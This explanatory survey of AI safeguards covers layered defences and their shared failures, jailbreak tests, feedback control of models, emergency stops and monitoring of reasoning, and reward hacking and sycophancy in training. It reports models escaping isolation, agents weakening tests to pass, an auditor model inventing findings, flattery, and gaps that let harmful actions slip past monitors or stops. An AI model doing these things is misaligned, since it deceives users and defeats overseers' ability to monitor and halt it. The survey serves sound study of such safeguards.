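GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a 2026 survey, covers five practices: removing dangerous material from training data, further training afterward, monitoring how people use the model, controlling who has access, and testing before release. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) describes developers as adopting defence in depth to limit the damage when one safeguard fails. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, treat safeguards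 built into the model as a first line of defence, and monitoring and control during use as a second. They list the benefits and weaknesses of each type. For example, content filters are vulnerable to some attacks, and human reviewers tend to trust the system too much.

Dung and Mai (*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, 2025) note that OpenAI names defence in depth as a core principle and that Google DeepMind invokes it against misuse. They ask how far different safeguards share the same weaknesses, which they believe nobody had studied in its own right.

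### Looking for shared weaknesses on paper

Dung and Mai's method is to list techniques for making AI systems safe, list the conditions under which each might fail, and look for conditions that appear more than once. They chose seven techniques:

- **Human feedback:** people rate a model's outputs, and training makes highly rated behaviour more likely.
- **AI feedback:** another model does the rating, following written principles.
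- **Weak-to-strong generalisation:** a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model, in the hope that the model will do better than its supervisor.
- **Debate:** two models argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge.
- **Representation engineering:** researchers find patterns of activity inside the model that go with traits such as honesty, and adjust them.
- **Iterated amplification:** a person divides a hard task among weaker AI systems, a new model learns from the combined result, and the process repeats.
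- **Scientist AI:** a proposed system would explain the world and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own.

They then considered seven conditions:

| Condition | Techniques that might fail |
|---|---|
| The technique costs more than developers will pay | Iterated amplification, Scientist AI, perhaps debate |
| AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate, perhaps Scientist AI |
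| Models learn early in training to fake good behaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering |
| AI systems collude with one another | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate, perhaps Scientist AI |
| Training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave widely | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Judging an answer is about as hard as producing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
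| Good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations | All except Scientist AI |

The three techniques that fit most easily into current training methods overlap heavily in the conditions under which they fail. AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation share six of these conditions, and human feedback has five of the six. Dung and Mai conclude that relying on these three techniques alone carries high risk.

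Dung and Mai recommend more research on techniques whose failures differ from those of the leading ones, often even if those techniques are less reliable individually. Debate and representation engineering look like a good pair, since only the last condition in the table affects both, but nobody has shown that debate works in practice. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have the fewest weaknesses, but they are expensive, so Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects might be better placed to develop them than companies racing each other. They also prioritise research on how good behaviour carries over to new situations, because almost every technique depends on it.

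Dung and Mai call the analysis exploratory, and some of its entries are debatable. For instance, they say in their discussion that iterated amplification may be vulnerable to deception and collusion, but their table marks it as vulnerable to neither. An entry means only that a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing, so two techniques with the same entry need not fail together. The table also does not give the probability of each condition. Counting entries favours a proposal like Scientist AI, whose practical problems have had little chance to appear.

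Even so, the table shows a dependence that the multiplication leaves out. Most of these conditions would affect the whole model rather than one request in a hundred. If a model had learned to fake good behaviour, all four techniques in that row could fail on it, and they would keep failing from one request to the next.

### Fixed rules and model judges

Dung and Mai left out monitoring and other safeguards that operate while a model is in use. Researchers can directly measure how often these safeguards fail together.

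Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, did this for AI agents, which can act through other software and might delete a database or publish a password. The test set had 1,119 proposed actions, of which 560 were dangerous enough to block. One layer consisted of 174 fixed rules that search the text of an action for particular patterns. The others were four language models acting as judges, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. Two of the pairs show the main result:

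| | Missed by each layer | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

To compare pairs with different miss rates, Yang calculated how many independent layers would let through the same share of dangerous actions. If g is the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates, then

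equivalent number of layers = ln w / ln g

For the two judges this is ln 0.052 / ln 0.105, or about 1.3. Across all pairs, two judges were equivalent to about 1.2 to 1.4 layers, while the rules and a judge were equivalent to about 1.9 to 2.1. (In these ranges, an action counts as missed if the layer only referred it to a person.) Combining judges from different companies made little difference, much as on voting panels.

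A layer's accuracy on its own was a poor guide to what it added to the other layers. For each possible group of three judges, Yang counted how many dangerous actions another layer would catch that the group had missed. Over the four groups, the fixed rules caught 86 in total and a fourth judge caught 22. Yang then added rules for cloud computing, which cut the rule layer's own miss rate from 13.9 to 11.1 per cent. The larger rule set still caught 86, because the judges had already caught all the additional dangerous actions it found.

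The results don't prove that rules and judges fail independently. Yang found no significant correlation between their failures, but had too little data to rule out a moderate one. The rules also missed 53 per cent of dangerous actions in a part of the test set they weren't designed for. On another research team's set of commands, where every layer missed most cases, the failures of rules and judges were only about halfway between independence and complete overlap.

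### Seven layers around one model

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) studied seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023. Two were filters that detected unusual text, and two were probes that read the model's internal state. A fifth was a guard model that classified requests and replies as harmful or harmless. The sixth added an instruction to refuse harmful requests, and the seventh ran the model on several altered copies of each request and took a vote. The researchers ran automated attacks with 100 harmful requests against each safeguard and recorded which requests succeeded.

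According to Yang's summary of an earlier version of the study, the error correlation ρ was positive in all fifteen measurable pairs, ranging from 0.30 to 0.75. Most of these associations disappeared when the researchers grouped the cases by difficulty. The safeguards seemed to fail together largely because the model was more likely to comply with some requests than with others.

For comparison, in the revised version Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked the model repeatedly with no safeguards. Separate runs succeeded on many of the same requests, with an average correlation of 0.62. None of the 21 pairs of safeguards had a measurably higher correlation. Allowing for difficulty removed 71 per cent of the average correlation among the 15 pairs that did not include the guard model. On Llama-2, which refuses more readily, it removed only 34 per cent.

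Researchers do not yet know how much of the overlap comes from hard cases and how much from weaknesses that the safeguards share. They have to estimate difficulty from the performance of other systems. Yang attributed between 32 and 62 per cent of the judges' excess joint failures to difficulty, depending on which systems were used and whether a referral to a person counted as a miss. A case that is hard for language models may also be easy for a fixed rule, and Littlewood and Miller allowed for this by giving each method its own difficulties. The cause affects which remedy will work, though not how many harmful cases get through today. A new type of safeguard should help if the existing ones share a weakness, but may not help if the cases are hard for any method.

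Weak safeguards make it harder to tell whether layers fail separately. When the researchers gave all seven safeguards the same 800 attacking prompts, one filter and one probe blocked none of them. Their errors had a correlation of 1 only because both missed every prompt. The guard model blocked 786, which left 14 failures, too few to compare with those of the other safeguards. This kind of measurement works best on safeguards that block some attacks but miss too many to be relied on.

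The complete stack also performed differently from what separate tests of its safeguards suggested. Leaving aside the guard model, each of the other six safeguards, used alone, let attacks succeed on 65 to 75 per cent of requests. Multiplying those six rates gives 14 per cent, but attacks succeeded on 57 per cent of requests when the six were used together. One reason for the gap is that attacks failed on 26 per cent of requests even with no safeguards, and the multiplication counts this resistance six times. But the share of requests on which attacks beat all six safeguards in separate tests was also too low an estimate, at 47 per cent. Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that developers should test the assembled stack, because the safeguards affect one another.

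### Why an adversary differs from chance

The figure of one in ten billion applies to cases that arrive at random, but an adversary looks for the cases that every layer misses. Ordinary users might almost never come across such a case, but someone who has found one can use it repeatedly and tell others about it. Against an adversary, the important quantity is the effort needed to find such a case, which w doesn't measure.

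Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that the classic models of redundant software assume a fixed, though possibly unknown, distribution of inputs. An attacker studies the safeguards and then changes that distribution. Alotaibi and Ahmed's guard model let through 3 per cent of one kind of attack and 19 per cent of another, so a measured failure rate is hard to interpret without knowing which attack produced it. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers consistently develop new attacks that succeed against leading models.

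Diversity still helps against an adversary if it leaves fewer gaps that all the layers share. But a low correlation on ordinary cases doesn't show that such gaps are hard to find. Yang's test had no adversary, so its estimate that rules and a judge count as about two layers doesn't apply to an adversary trying to get past both. The adversary could also be the model itself, particularly if it can recognise tests and behave well only during them.

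### What makes layers more separate?

Layers are less likely to share errors if they use different information. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) recommends giving safeguards partly independent observations, models and authority, so that one corrupted sensor or component can't defeat them all. In Yang's data, a judge missed a few dangerous actions on one part of the test set when it saw only the action itself, but none when it also saw a description written by a person. Those descriptions were honest, but if an agent wrote its own and several judges relied on it, a misleading description could presumably fool them all.

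Combining different mechanisms also helps layers fail separately. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, notes that mathematical proofs and programs that follow fixed procedures don't have the blind spots that models from separate companies can share, at least for the kinds of fault they cover. Ghanem proposes testing a model that checks another model's code by comparing how often it misses that model's flaws with how often it misses flaws from other sources. If it misses 30 per cent of the other model's flaws but only 10 per cent of those from other sources, the two models fail together three times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

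Fixed limits on permissions work without judging what an action means. An agent with read-only access to a database can't delete its contents, even if every judge approves the deletion. Bengio and colleagues call sandboxing, which keeps an agent from directly affecting the outside world, an effective way to limit harm, though it prevents some useful tasks. These limits can fail in different ways from judges, such as through a bug in the software that enforces them. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that during internal cybersecurity tests, the company's models got past controls meant to isolate them.

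A human reviewer can bring outside knowledge, but not by simply accepting the system's recommendation. Ghanem points out that reviewers who see the recommendation before forming their own view are no longer independent of the system. They should therefore judge the case first, which takes time and is impossible for a chat service with millions of users. Ghanem also leaves it to people to decide what the system should do, because an automatic check against a mistaken specification won't catch the mistake.

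Referring an action to a person is a safeguard only if someone is there to respond. One of Yang's judges often referred actions for human review. It missed 1.4 per cent of dangerous actions if referrals counted as catches, but 9.8 per cent if they did not.

### Are imperfect layers still worth having?

Correlation reduces the benefit of a second layer without necessarily removing it. If the first layer fails at rate p₁, adding a second lowers the failure rate by

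p₁ × (1 − chance that the second fails when the first has failed)

A second layer adds protection whenever it catches anything that the first misses. Yang's two judges were strongly correlated, yet using both instead of one cut the share of missed actions from 10.5 to 5.2 per cent. That is a large gain for an operator who can afford a second judge, though far smaller than independent judges would give.

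A layer that looks useless in one test may be valuable in another. One of Alotaibi and Ahmed's text filters stopped every attack of one kind and none of another. Since nobody knows which attack will come next, keeping several types of safeguard makes it more likely that one of them will stop it. Dung and Mai similarly argue for keeping some techniques in reserve, so that developers can switch to them if a new problem, such as resistance to shutdown, becomes serious.

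The main argument against adding more layers is the number of harmless requests they block. Any one layer can stop a request, so their false alarms accumulate. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested this with 100 harmless prompts written as counterparts to the harmful ones:

| | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 74% | 8% |
| Guard model alone | 3% | 26% |
| All seven safeguards | 2% | 83% |

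The difference between 3 and 2 per cent could be due to chance. The full stack refused 23 harmless prompts that none of its safeguards refused when tested alone. For that model and that kind of attack, adding the other six safeguards to the guard model gave little measurable extra protection and more than tripled the number of harmless prompts refused.

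## Can a feedback loop keep a running AI model on course?

A feedback loop can turn a bad output into a good one, whereas a safeguard can only block it. The loop needs something that measures what is wrong with the output, and the model needs a chance to revise it. Many AI agents already work this way. As with a thermostat or an autopilot, the result depends largely on what the sensor can detect and how soon the correction arrives.

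### A coding agent that tests its own work

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a shopping website that sometimes charges customers twice. The agent reads the code, changes it and runs the project's tests. If a test fails, the error message goes back to the model, which tries another change. The parts of this loop match those of a flight-control loop:

| | Airliner | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
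| Thing under control | The aircraft | The website's code |
| Set point | The pilot's command | Every test passes |
| Sensor | Motion and air-data sensors | The tests |
| Controller | Flight control computers | The model and the software around it |
| Time for one correction | A fraction of a second | Seconds to minutes, or longer if the tests are slow |

Engineers call the software around the model the harness. It assembles the text the model receives, runs the tools the model calls, and determines when to retry or stop. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) treats the harness as the controller and the model as an open-loop part inside it. The model retains nothing from one step to the next except what the harness includes in its input. If the harness cuts an error message to save space, the model can't respond to the error.

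Some argue that the harness often matters more than the choice of model. Six leading models working in the same harness scored between 41.0 and 45.9 per cent on a set of long programming tasks. The best of them, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 55.4 per cent in a different harness. That 9.5-point gain is about twice the gap between the best and worst models. Feedback may explain only part of it, since harnesses also differ in the tools and information they provide. In one company's tests, cutting an agent's tools from fifteen to two raised its success rate from 80 to 100 per cent.

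Zhang and colleagues define control lag as the number of steps between the harness detecting a problem and the correction reaching the model. During those steps the model keeps building on the mistake. The definition leaves out the time before detection, which can be longer. If the harness runs the tests after every tenth change, a mistake in the first change can go unnoticed for nine more changes.

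Some mistakes go unnoticed indefinitely because tests check only what somebody thought to check. On the shopping website, a test might confirm that a customer who clicks once pays once. If the double charge happens only when a phone loses its connection and sends the order again, every test passes and the agent stops without fixing the bug. The agent's change might also write card numbers to a log file, which no test of the payment total would reveal. A wrong test does more damage, because the agent will change correct code until it passes. An agent that can edit the tests can also reach its set point by weakening them.

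Rare errors are hard to catch even with good tests. The 16 agent-written programs that shared a geometry mistake failed on 419 inputs in a million. A program with that failure rate has a 92 per cent chance of passing 200 random tests, and if it passes, the feedback loop has no detected error to correct.

### Steering a model's internal state

Tests correct an agent after it has written something, while other methods influence the model earlier. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods that adjust a model's prompt, its parameters, or its internal state while it runs. Activation steering is one way to adjust the internal state.

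The layers of a model add in turn to its internal state, a long list of numbers called a vector. Certain directions in this state are associated with traits such as rudeness or refusal. To find the direction for toxic language, researchers run the model on toxic and harmless text, average the internal state at each layer for each kind of text, and subtract one average from the other. The difference, r, is a steering vector. Adding a multiple of r to the internal state while the model runs pushes that state towards the harmless average.

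Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* that three common steering methods act as proportional controllers, with the model's layers taking the place of time. At each layer, the method applies a correction proportional to the error r, the gap between the two averages. A proportional heater leaves a room slightly too cold, and proportional steering likewise leaves part of the gap if something keeps pushing the state away from the target. In steering, that disturbance comes from differences between individual prompts, which an average can't capture.

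Their remedy is to add integral and derivative terms. With the same three strengths as in the heating controller, the correction at layer k is

u(k) = K₁r(k) + K₂[r(0) + … + r(k−1)] + K₃[r(k) − r(k−1)]

Suppose the gap along one direction is 1.0, 0.6 and 0.5 at three successive layers, and the proportional, integral and derivative strengths are 1, 0.1 and 0.05. At the third layer, the proportional term gives 0.5. The integral term adds 0.16 because the gap has persisted, and the derivative term subtracts 0.005 because the gap is closing.

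Nguyen and colleagues tracked the gap through Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, and through an untrained network with 150 layers. Proportional steering left a lasting gap. Adding the integral term removed it but caused a large overshoot, which the derivative term reduced.

They then measured how often two models wrote toxic text in response to 1,000 prompts. The table compares a strong proportional method with the same method after adding the other two terms. The last column is the score on a broad multiple-choice exam, which shows how much the steering harmed the model's other abilities:

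| | Toxic, according to a classifier | Toxic, according to an AI judge | Exam score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B, no steering | 4.2% | 13.4% | 53.1% |
| Proportional | 0.7% | 3.2% | 51.8% |
| All three terms | 0.5% | 2.9% | 51.3% |
| Llama3-8B, no steering | 5.8% | 15.0% | 65.3% |
| Proportional | 1.2% | 5.1% | 64.2% |
| All three terms | 0.7% | 4.4% | 64.5% |

Proportional steering alone achieved at least 90 per cent of the reduction in every case. The extra terms helped in all four comparisons, but the gains were about as large as the variation between runs, or smaller. These models may not show the full benefit that the theory predicts, because a steady error needs time to build up and an ordinary language model has only a few dozen layers.

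A controller will also steer a model toward a harmful set point. Nguyen and colleagues used the same method to make models comply with dangerous requests. On Qwen2.5-14B, attacks succeeded 90.4 per cent of the time with an ordinary steering vector and 92.7 per cent with the extra terms added.

The feedback in this method takes place before anyone uses the model. Researchers calculate the vectors from averages over training prompts, allowing at each layer for the corrections they made at earlier ones. The model then receives the same vectors for every request, so the correction doesn't grow if one user's prompt pushes it unusually hard towards toxic language. This is like setting the heater in the heated room according to last winter's average temperatures. Directional ablation, one of the three common methods, is closer to live feedback because it removes however much of the unwanted direction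 the current state contains. But it still measures the internal state, not whether the resulting text is toxic.

### When do corrected forecasts stop drifting?

A language model's output becomes part of its next input, so an early mistake can grow. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, studied this in forecasting, where it is easy to measure. For example, a model that predicts electricity demand hour by hour uses its own forecast for one o'clock to predict two o'clock. Let x be the gap between the true value and the forecast, and let n be the new error that the model makes at each step. Over small errors, roughly,

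x(t+1) = A·x(t) + n(t)

where A is the factor by which an existing error carries over to the next step. If A = 1.2, an error of 1 unit grows to about 38 units in 20 steps. A more accurate model starts with a smaller error, but the error still grows at the same rate.

Now suppose the system knows its present error and adds it to the next forecast. The equation becomes

x(t+1) = (A − 1)·x(t) + n(t)

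With A = 1.2, only a fifth of each error now carries over to the next step. Old errors shrink toward zero if A − 1 is always between −q and q for some q below 1, which is called the contraction condition. When the model forecasts several quantities at once, A is a matrix, and the condition limits how much A minus the identity matrix can stretch any error. If the new error at each step is never larger than γ, the total error can't exceed γ/(1 − q) in the long run. For γ = 0.1 and q = 0.2, this limit is 0.125.

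The condition fails if A is 2 or more, so Zhang and colleagues also train the forecaster to be less sensitive to small changes in its input. By the same equation, correction can do harm when A is small. With A = 0.3, an uncorrected error shrinks to 30 per cent of its size at the next step, but a corrected one changes sign and shrinks only to 70 per cent. Feedback of this strength speeds up recovery only if A is above one half.

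All this assumes that the error is already known, but the true demand at two o'clock can't be measured before then. Zhang and colleagues therefore train a second component to estimate the error from the earlier forecasts. If its estimates are never off by more than η, the long-run limit rises to (γ + η)/(1 − q). With η = 0.3, the limit in the example rises from 0.125 to 0.5.

The proof's weakest assumption is the limit on η. The loop doesn't measure the world during the forecast, so if a large factory closes without warning, neither the forecaster nor the estimator has any information about it, and both can be wrong in the same direction. A system that received the actual demand every hour would have a real sensor. The method improved long-range accuracy on standard tests, but Zhang and colleagues present the condition as a guide to design, not a guarantee for the complete system.

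### A simple controller that takes over

Control engineers can get a guarantee about a system without proving anything about its learned component. A complex controller normally runs the system, and a simpler, verified one takes over when the system nears a limit. Lui Sha, who doubted that writing several versions of a program was worth the money, developed this arrangement with colleagues in the 1990s as the Simplex architecture. Engineers call the general practice runtime assurance.

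The limit has to leave the simple controller enough room to act. Suppose a learned controller drives a warehouse robot at 2 metres per second, and the simple controller can slow it by 1 metre per second every second. The robot then needs 2 metres to stop. If the guard takes half a second to detect an obstacle and apply the brakes, the robot travels another metre before it starts to slow, so the guard must take over 3 metres from the obstacle. At 4 metres per second, it must take over 10 metres away. Engineers can work this out from the speed, the brakes and the delay, without understanding how the learned controller chooses its route.

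A gentler version changes the learned controller's command only as much as safety requires. Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, describe filters that do this with a control barrier function, h, which is positive while the system is safe. In the simplest case, h is the distance left before the limit, and the filter enforces

rate of change of h ≥ −αh

With α = 0.5 per second, the robot may approach at up to 2 metres per second when 4 metres remain, but only at up to 0.5 metres per second when 1 metre remains. If the learned controller outputs a speed of 3 metres per second at a distance of 4 metres, the filter reduces it to 2.

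In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) favour guards because they don't think engineers can understand a learned component well enough to assure it, and testing alone can't establish very low failure rates. The approach works best where the guard can detect danger without AI. For example, ordinary navigation equipment can detect when a drone is about to leave its permitted airspace, and an ordinary guidance system can turn it back.

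A self-driving car is harder to guard because the guard needs data on where other road users are. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle. Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her, from vehicle to other to bicycle to unknown, and never determined where she was heading. A guard could not have applied even perfect collision-avoidance rules without information about her path. Cars now combine sensor data better, but Bloomfield and Rushby say that nobody knows how to assure those methods either.

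They compare several arrangements, including these:

| Guard | Can engineers assure it? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional software with its own simple sensors | Yes | Crude responses, such as emergency braking, and no protection from some hazards |
| Conventional rules applied to the AI's picture of the road | No | The rules can't protect anyone the AI overlooks |
| The same rules, with different AI systems building the picture together | Weakly | All the systems may fail on the same hard cases |
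| AI-based guard plus a conventional backup | Yes | The layers can interfere with one another |

In the last arrangement, the backup provides the assurance, and the AI-based guard reduces how often the backup has to act. Suppose the main system identifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The backup can't recognise boxes, so it would brake hard at the last moment. A guard that detects an unidentified obstacle from further away can change lanes first. Designers can also make the task easier to guard. A driverless shuttle bus on its own track, for instance, doesn't need to recognise pedestrians and cyclists.

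Much of what language models do can't be checked against a simple limit such as a vehicle's stopping distance. A simple guard can keep a coding agent from changing files outside its project, but it can't check whether the agent's new payment code is correct.

### Language models as slow supervisors

Speed is another reason to keep a language model out of the innermost loop. Du and Chan surveyed research on language models in robots, vehicles, industrial plants and networks, and found that the model usually acts as a supervisor. It chooses targets, limits or settings every few seconds or minutes, while a conventional controller responds within milliseconds.

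In a heating system, a language model could read the residents' calendar and choose a set point, and a thermostat could hold the room at that temperature. If the model's reply is late or never arrives, the thermostat keeps the last set point. If the model outputs a set point of 60°C, a filter that accepts only 16 to 24°C rejects it.

Du and Chan suggest analysing the model's faults with tools that engineers use for unreliable networks. They treat a slow reply as a delay, a failed reply as a lost message, and an invented value as a disturbance. If the inner loop can cope with disturbances of limited size, and the model's errors are limited, the whole system should stay within some range of its target. Larger errors and longer gaps between replies widen that range. Du and Chan call this a template for proofs, not a theorem. In the heating example, the filter limits the model's errors, since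 the model alone might output any setting. But 16°C passes the filter and could be a poor choice for a house with a newborn baby.

Some systems give the model a more direct role, and the guarantees weaken as it gets closer to the fast loop:

- LLM4PLC uses a model to write code for industrial controllers. The system verifies the code before it runs any machinery, so conventional guarantees can apply.
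- SayCan has a model suggest a robot's next task every few seconds, and a second learned component rules out tasks that the robot can't do at that moment.
- RT-2 produces the robot's movements directly, in less than a second, with essentially no formal guarantee.

Du and Chan say the separation reflects what engineers can prove today rather than a permanent limit. They consider the lack of stability proofs for systems that contain language models the field's main open problem.

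### Emergency stops

Stopping a model is feedback with a single response. It can't correct the work, but it can limit the damage, depending on how quickly the model stops. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes safeguards from training to public release, including a way to stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, adds that a training job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet.

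OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the central system that carries out the stop, and a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains the steps. A monitoring model reads the reasoning and actions of the model under training. If it finds a serious problem, it can raise an alarm or pause the job by sending the job's number to Control Room. The next time that job requests output from the model, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses if it doesn't. The stop can be delayed by up to 35 seconds because the software briefly stores recent permissions. OpenAI is trying to make it immediate.

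The 35 seconds begin only when someone, or the monitor, has decided to stop the job. OpenAI had announced stronger monitoring in August 2026, in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, and TechSpot reported the targets for the earlier stages:

| Stage | Longest delay |
|---|---|
| From misbehaviour to detection | Unknown, and unlimited if the monitor misses it |
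| From detection to an alert | 30 minutes |
| From the alert to a pause, unless staff dismiss it as a false alarm | 30 minutes |
| From the order to the end of output | 35 seconds |

If every stage took its full time, the final one would account for about 1 per cent of the delay after detection. An agent that acts every five seconds could take seven actions in 35 seconds, but more than 700 in an hour. The response should be much faster when the monitor pauses the job itself, so making the last step immediate would help most in those cases and hardly at all when people have to investigate first. One stage can also fail to trigger the next. Olivier (2026), in *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter*, lists an alert that did not trigger the expected stop among OpenAI's reasons for revising its procedures.

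The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the monitoring relies mainly on the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI has acknowledged that this reasoning doesn't always reflect the model's motives accurately. If a model did something harmful while its written reasoning looked innocent, the monitoring might never trigger the stop. The monitoring also uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the models it monitors.

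Control Room also stops output if it breaks down or if someone switches it off or tampers with it. That rule is sensible for research jobs, which can usually stop without hurting anyone. It would be dangerous for a model that keeps an aircraft in the air, and it is better for a heating supervisor to keep the last set point. Even in a research job, stopping the model can't undo what it has already done. Control Room works by refusing requests for more output, so a program that an agent started on another computer could keep running after the agent stopped.

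## When does feedback during training make a model worse?

Feedback during training changes a model's parameters, unlike corrections to a running model. If the measurement behind the feedback is wrong, training builds the error into every copy of the model. Developers also tend to continue training while the score is rising, but beyond some point the model can get worse even as its score improves.

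### A thermostat with a moving target

Developers often improve a language model by reinforcement learning, which makes highly scored behaviour more likely. The score may come from people, from an automatic test, or from a reward model, a second network that learns to predict which answers people prefer. In a common version, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, a grader scores them, and a program calculates how each compares with the rest:

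advantage = (score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores

If four answers score 2, 4, 4 and 6, their advantages are −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. The program adjusts the weights to make the last answer more likely and the first less likely, then moves on to another prompt.

A thermostat stops heating when the room reaches its set point. During training, the reference point is the average score of the model's own answers, which rises as the model improves, so the feedback always pushes for a slightly higher score. That score is also only a measurable proxy for what the developer wants, as when a user's thumbs-up stands in for helpfulness.

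The grader's score eventually levels off. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), it rises at a rate proportional to the spread of scores among answers to the same prompt. Once all the answers score alike, training has no higher-scoring answers to select. This can happen because every answer is excellent or because every answer exploits the same weakness in the grader.

### Goodhart's law

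The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers rely on it for control. In AI, Goodhart's law usually means that a proxy stops being a good measure of the intended goal when a system optimises it hard.

Suppose training makes a model more agreeable, and a measures how far this has gone. Courtesy and encouragement benefit the user by 6a, while endorsing the user's mistakes does harm of a². The raters notice only a quarter of the harm, so

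score = 6a − a²/4

true value = 6a − a²

| Agreeableness (a) | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 11 | 8 |
| 3 | 15.75 | 9 |
| 4 | 20 | 8 |
| 6 | 27 | 0 |
| 8 | 32 | −16 |
| 12 | 36 | −72 |

The score and the true value rise together up to a = 3, so a developer who checked early would conclude that the score was a good guide to the true value. After that, more training lowers the true value while the score keeps rising until a = 12.

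Better raters would change the result a great deal. If they noticed half the harm, the score would peak at a = 6, where the true value is back to 0. If they noticed three quarters of it, the score would peak at a = 4, where the true value is 8, close to the best possible.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton found the same rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They optimised language models against a small reward model and used a larger one to stand in for people's real preferences. The score from the small model kept rising, while the score from the larger one rose and then fell.

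Measuring performance differently can also help. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to investigate other models for hidden behaviours. When they rewarded it for concerning findings, it learned to make them up. When they used targets with planted behaviours and a pass-or-fail reward, it learned to state conclusions it had not established. Training worked better when a judge compared two investigations of the same target and the researchers mixed in targets with no hidden behaviours. Haiku 4.5 then scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the larger Opus 4.6, and rarely raised false alarms.

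In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that some gap between a developer's intentions and a model's behaviour is inevitable, because nobody can write down exactly what people want and because models, data and computing time are too limited to meet even a perfect objective fully. They also argue that nobody can find in advance the point past which more optimisation makes a model worse. In the example above, stopping at a = 3 requires knowing the true value, which the raters can't fully measure. They therefore call for a limit on how strongly developers optimise general-purpose AI.

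They also make the stronger claim that a severe decline is plausibly the default under strong optimisation. This claim is less certain, because the size of the decline depends on the kind of gap. For example, if raters missed a quarter of the harm, their feedback would still stop training near the best point.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because the updated model flattered people. It praised poor ideas, and OpenAI said it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI explained what went wrong in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May.

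The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

A small change in how feedback signals are weighted can make a model worse. Suppose the main signal takes 1 point off a flattering answer, while user ratings add 2. If the main signal has 80 per cent of the weight and user ratings have the rest, flattery changes the score by −0.8 + 0.4 = −0.4, so training discourages it. If the main signal has 60 per cent, the change is −0.6 + 0.8 = +0.2, so training encourages it.

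The new model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured flattery. Users in a small trial also seemed to like the model. The trial was a poor check on the new reward signal because both measured user approval, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well on both. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. Their judgement provided a different kind of check and was correct, but OpenAI gave more weight to the test and trial results and released the update.

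The release finished on Friday 25 April. On Sunday OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced the flattery, and on Monday it began a roughly 24-hour process of restoring the previous version. It then promised to test for flattery before releases and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when other measurements looked good.

OpenAI fixed the fault quickly because users could see it and the company had kept the old model. A fault that appears only when nobody is checking would be harder to notice.

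### Do models learn to please the grader?

A model might learn to work out what its grader wants and do that. During training it would look the same as a model that does what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards what they intend. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call this reward-seeking, and measure it by changing what a model believes about its grader:

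1. They write thousands of artificial documents, such as news articles and company memos, stating that graders prefer one thing and that users or developers prefer the opposite. In the simplest tests, the disagreement is over a harmless matter of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks.
2. They train one copy of the model on these documents, and another copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
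3. They give both copies the same tasks and compare what they do. A model that follows its grader will switch styles between the two copies in one direction, and a model that follows its users will switch in the other.

The documents describe only what each party prefers, never how AI models respond, so that the model has no example to imitate. The model is also less likely to recognise a test when the beliefs are in its training data than when the grader's preference appears in the prompt.

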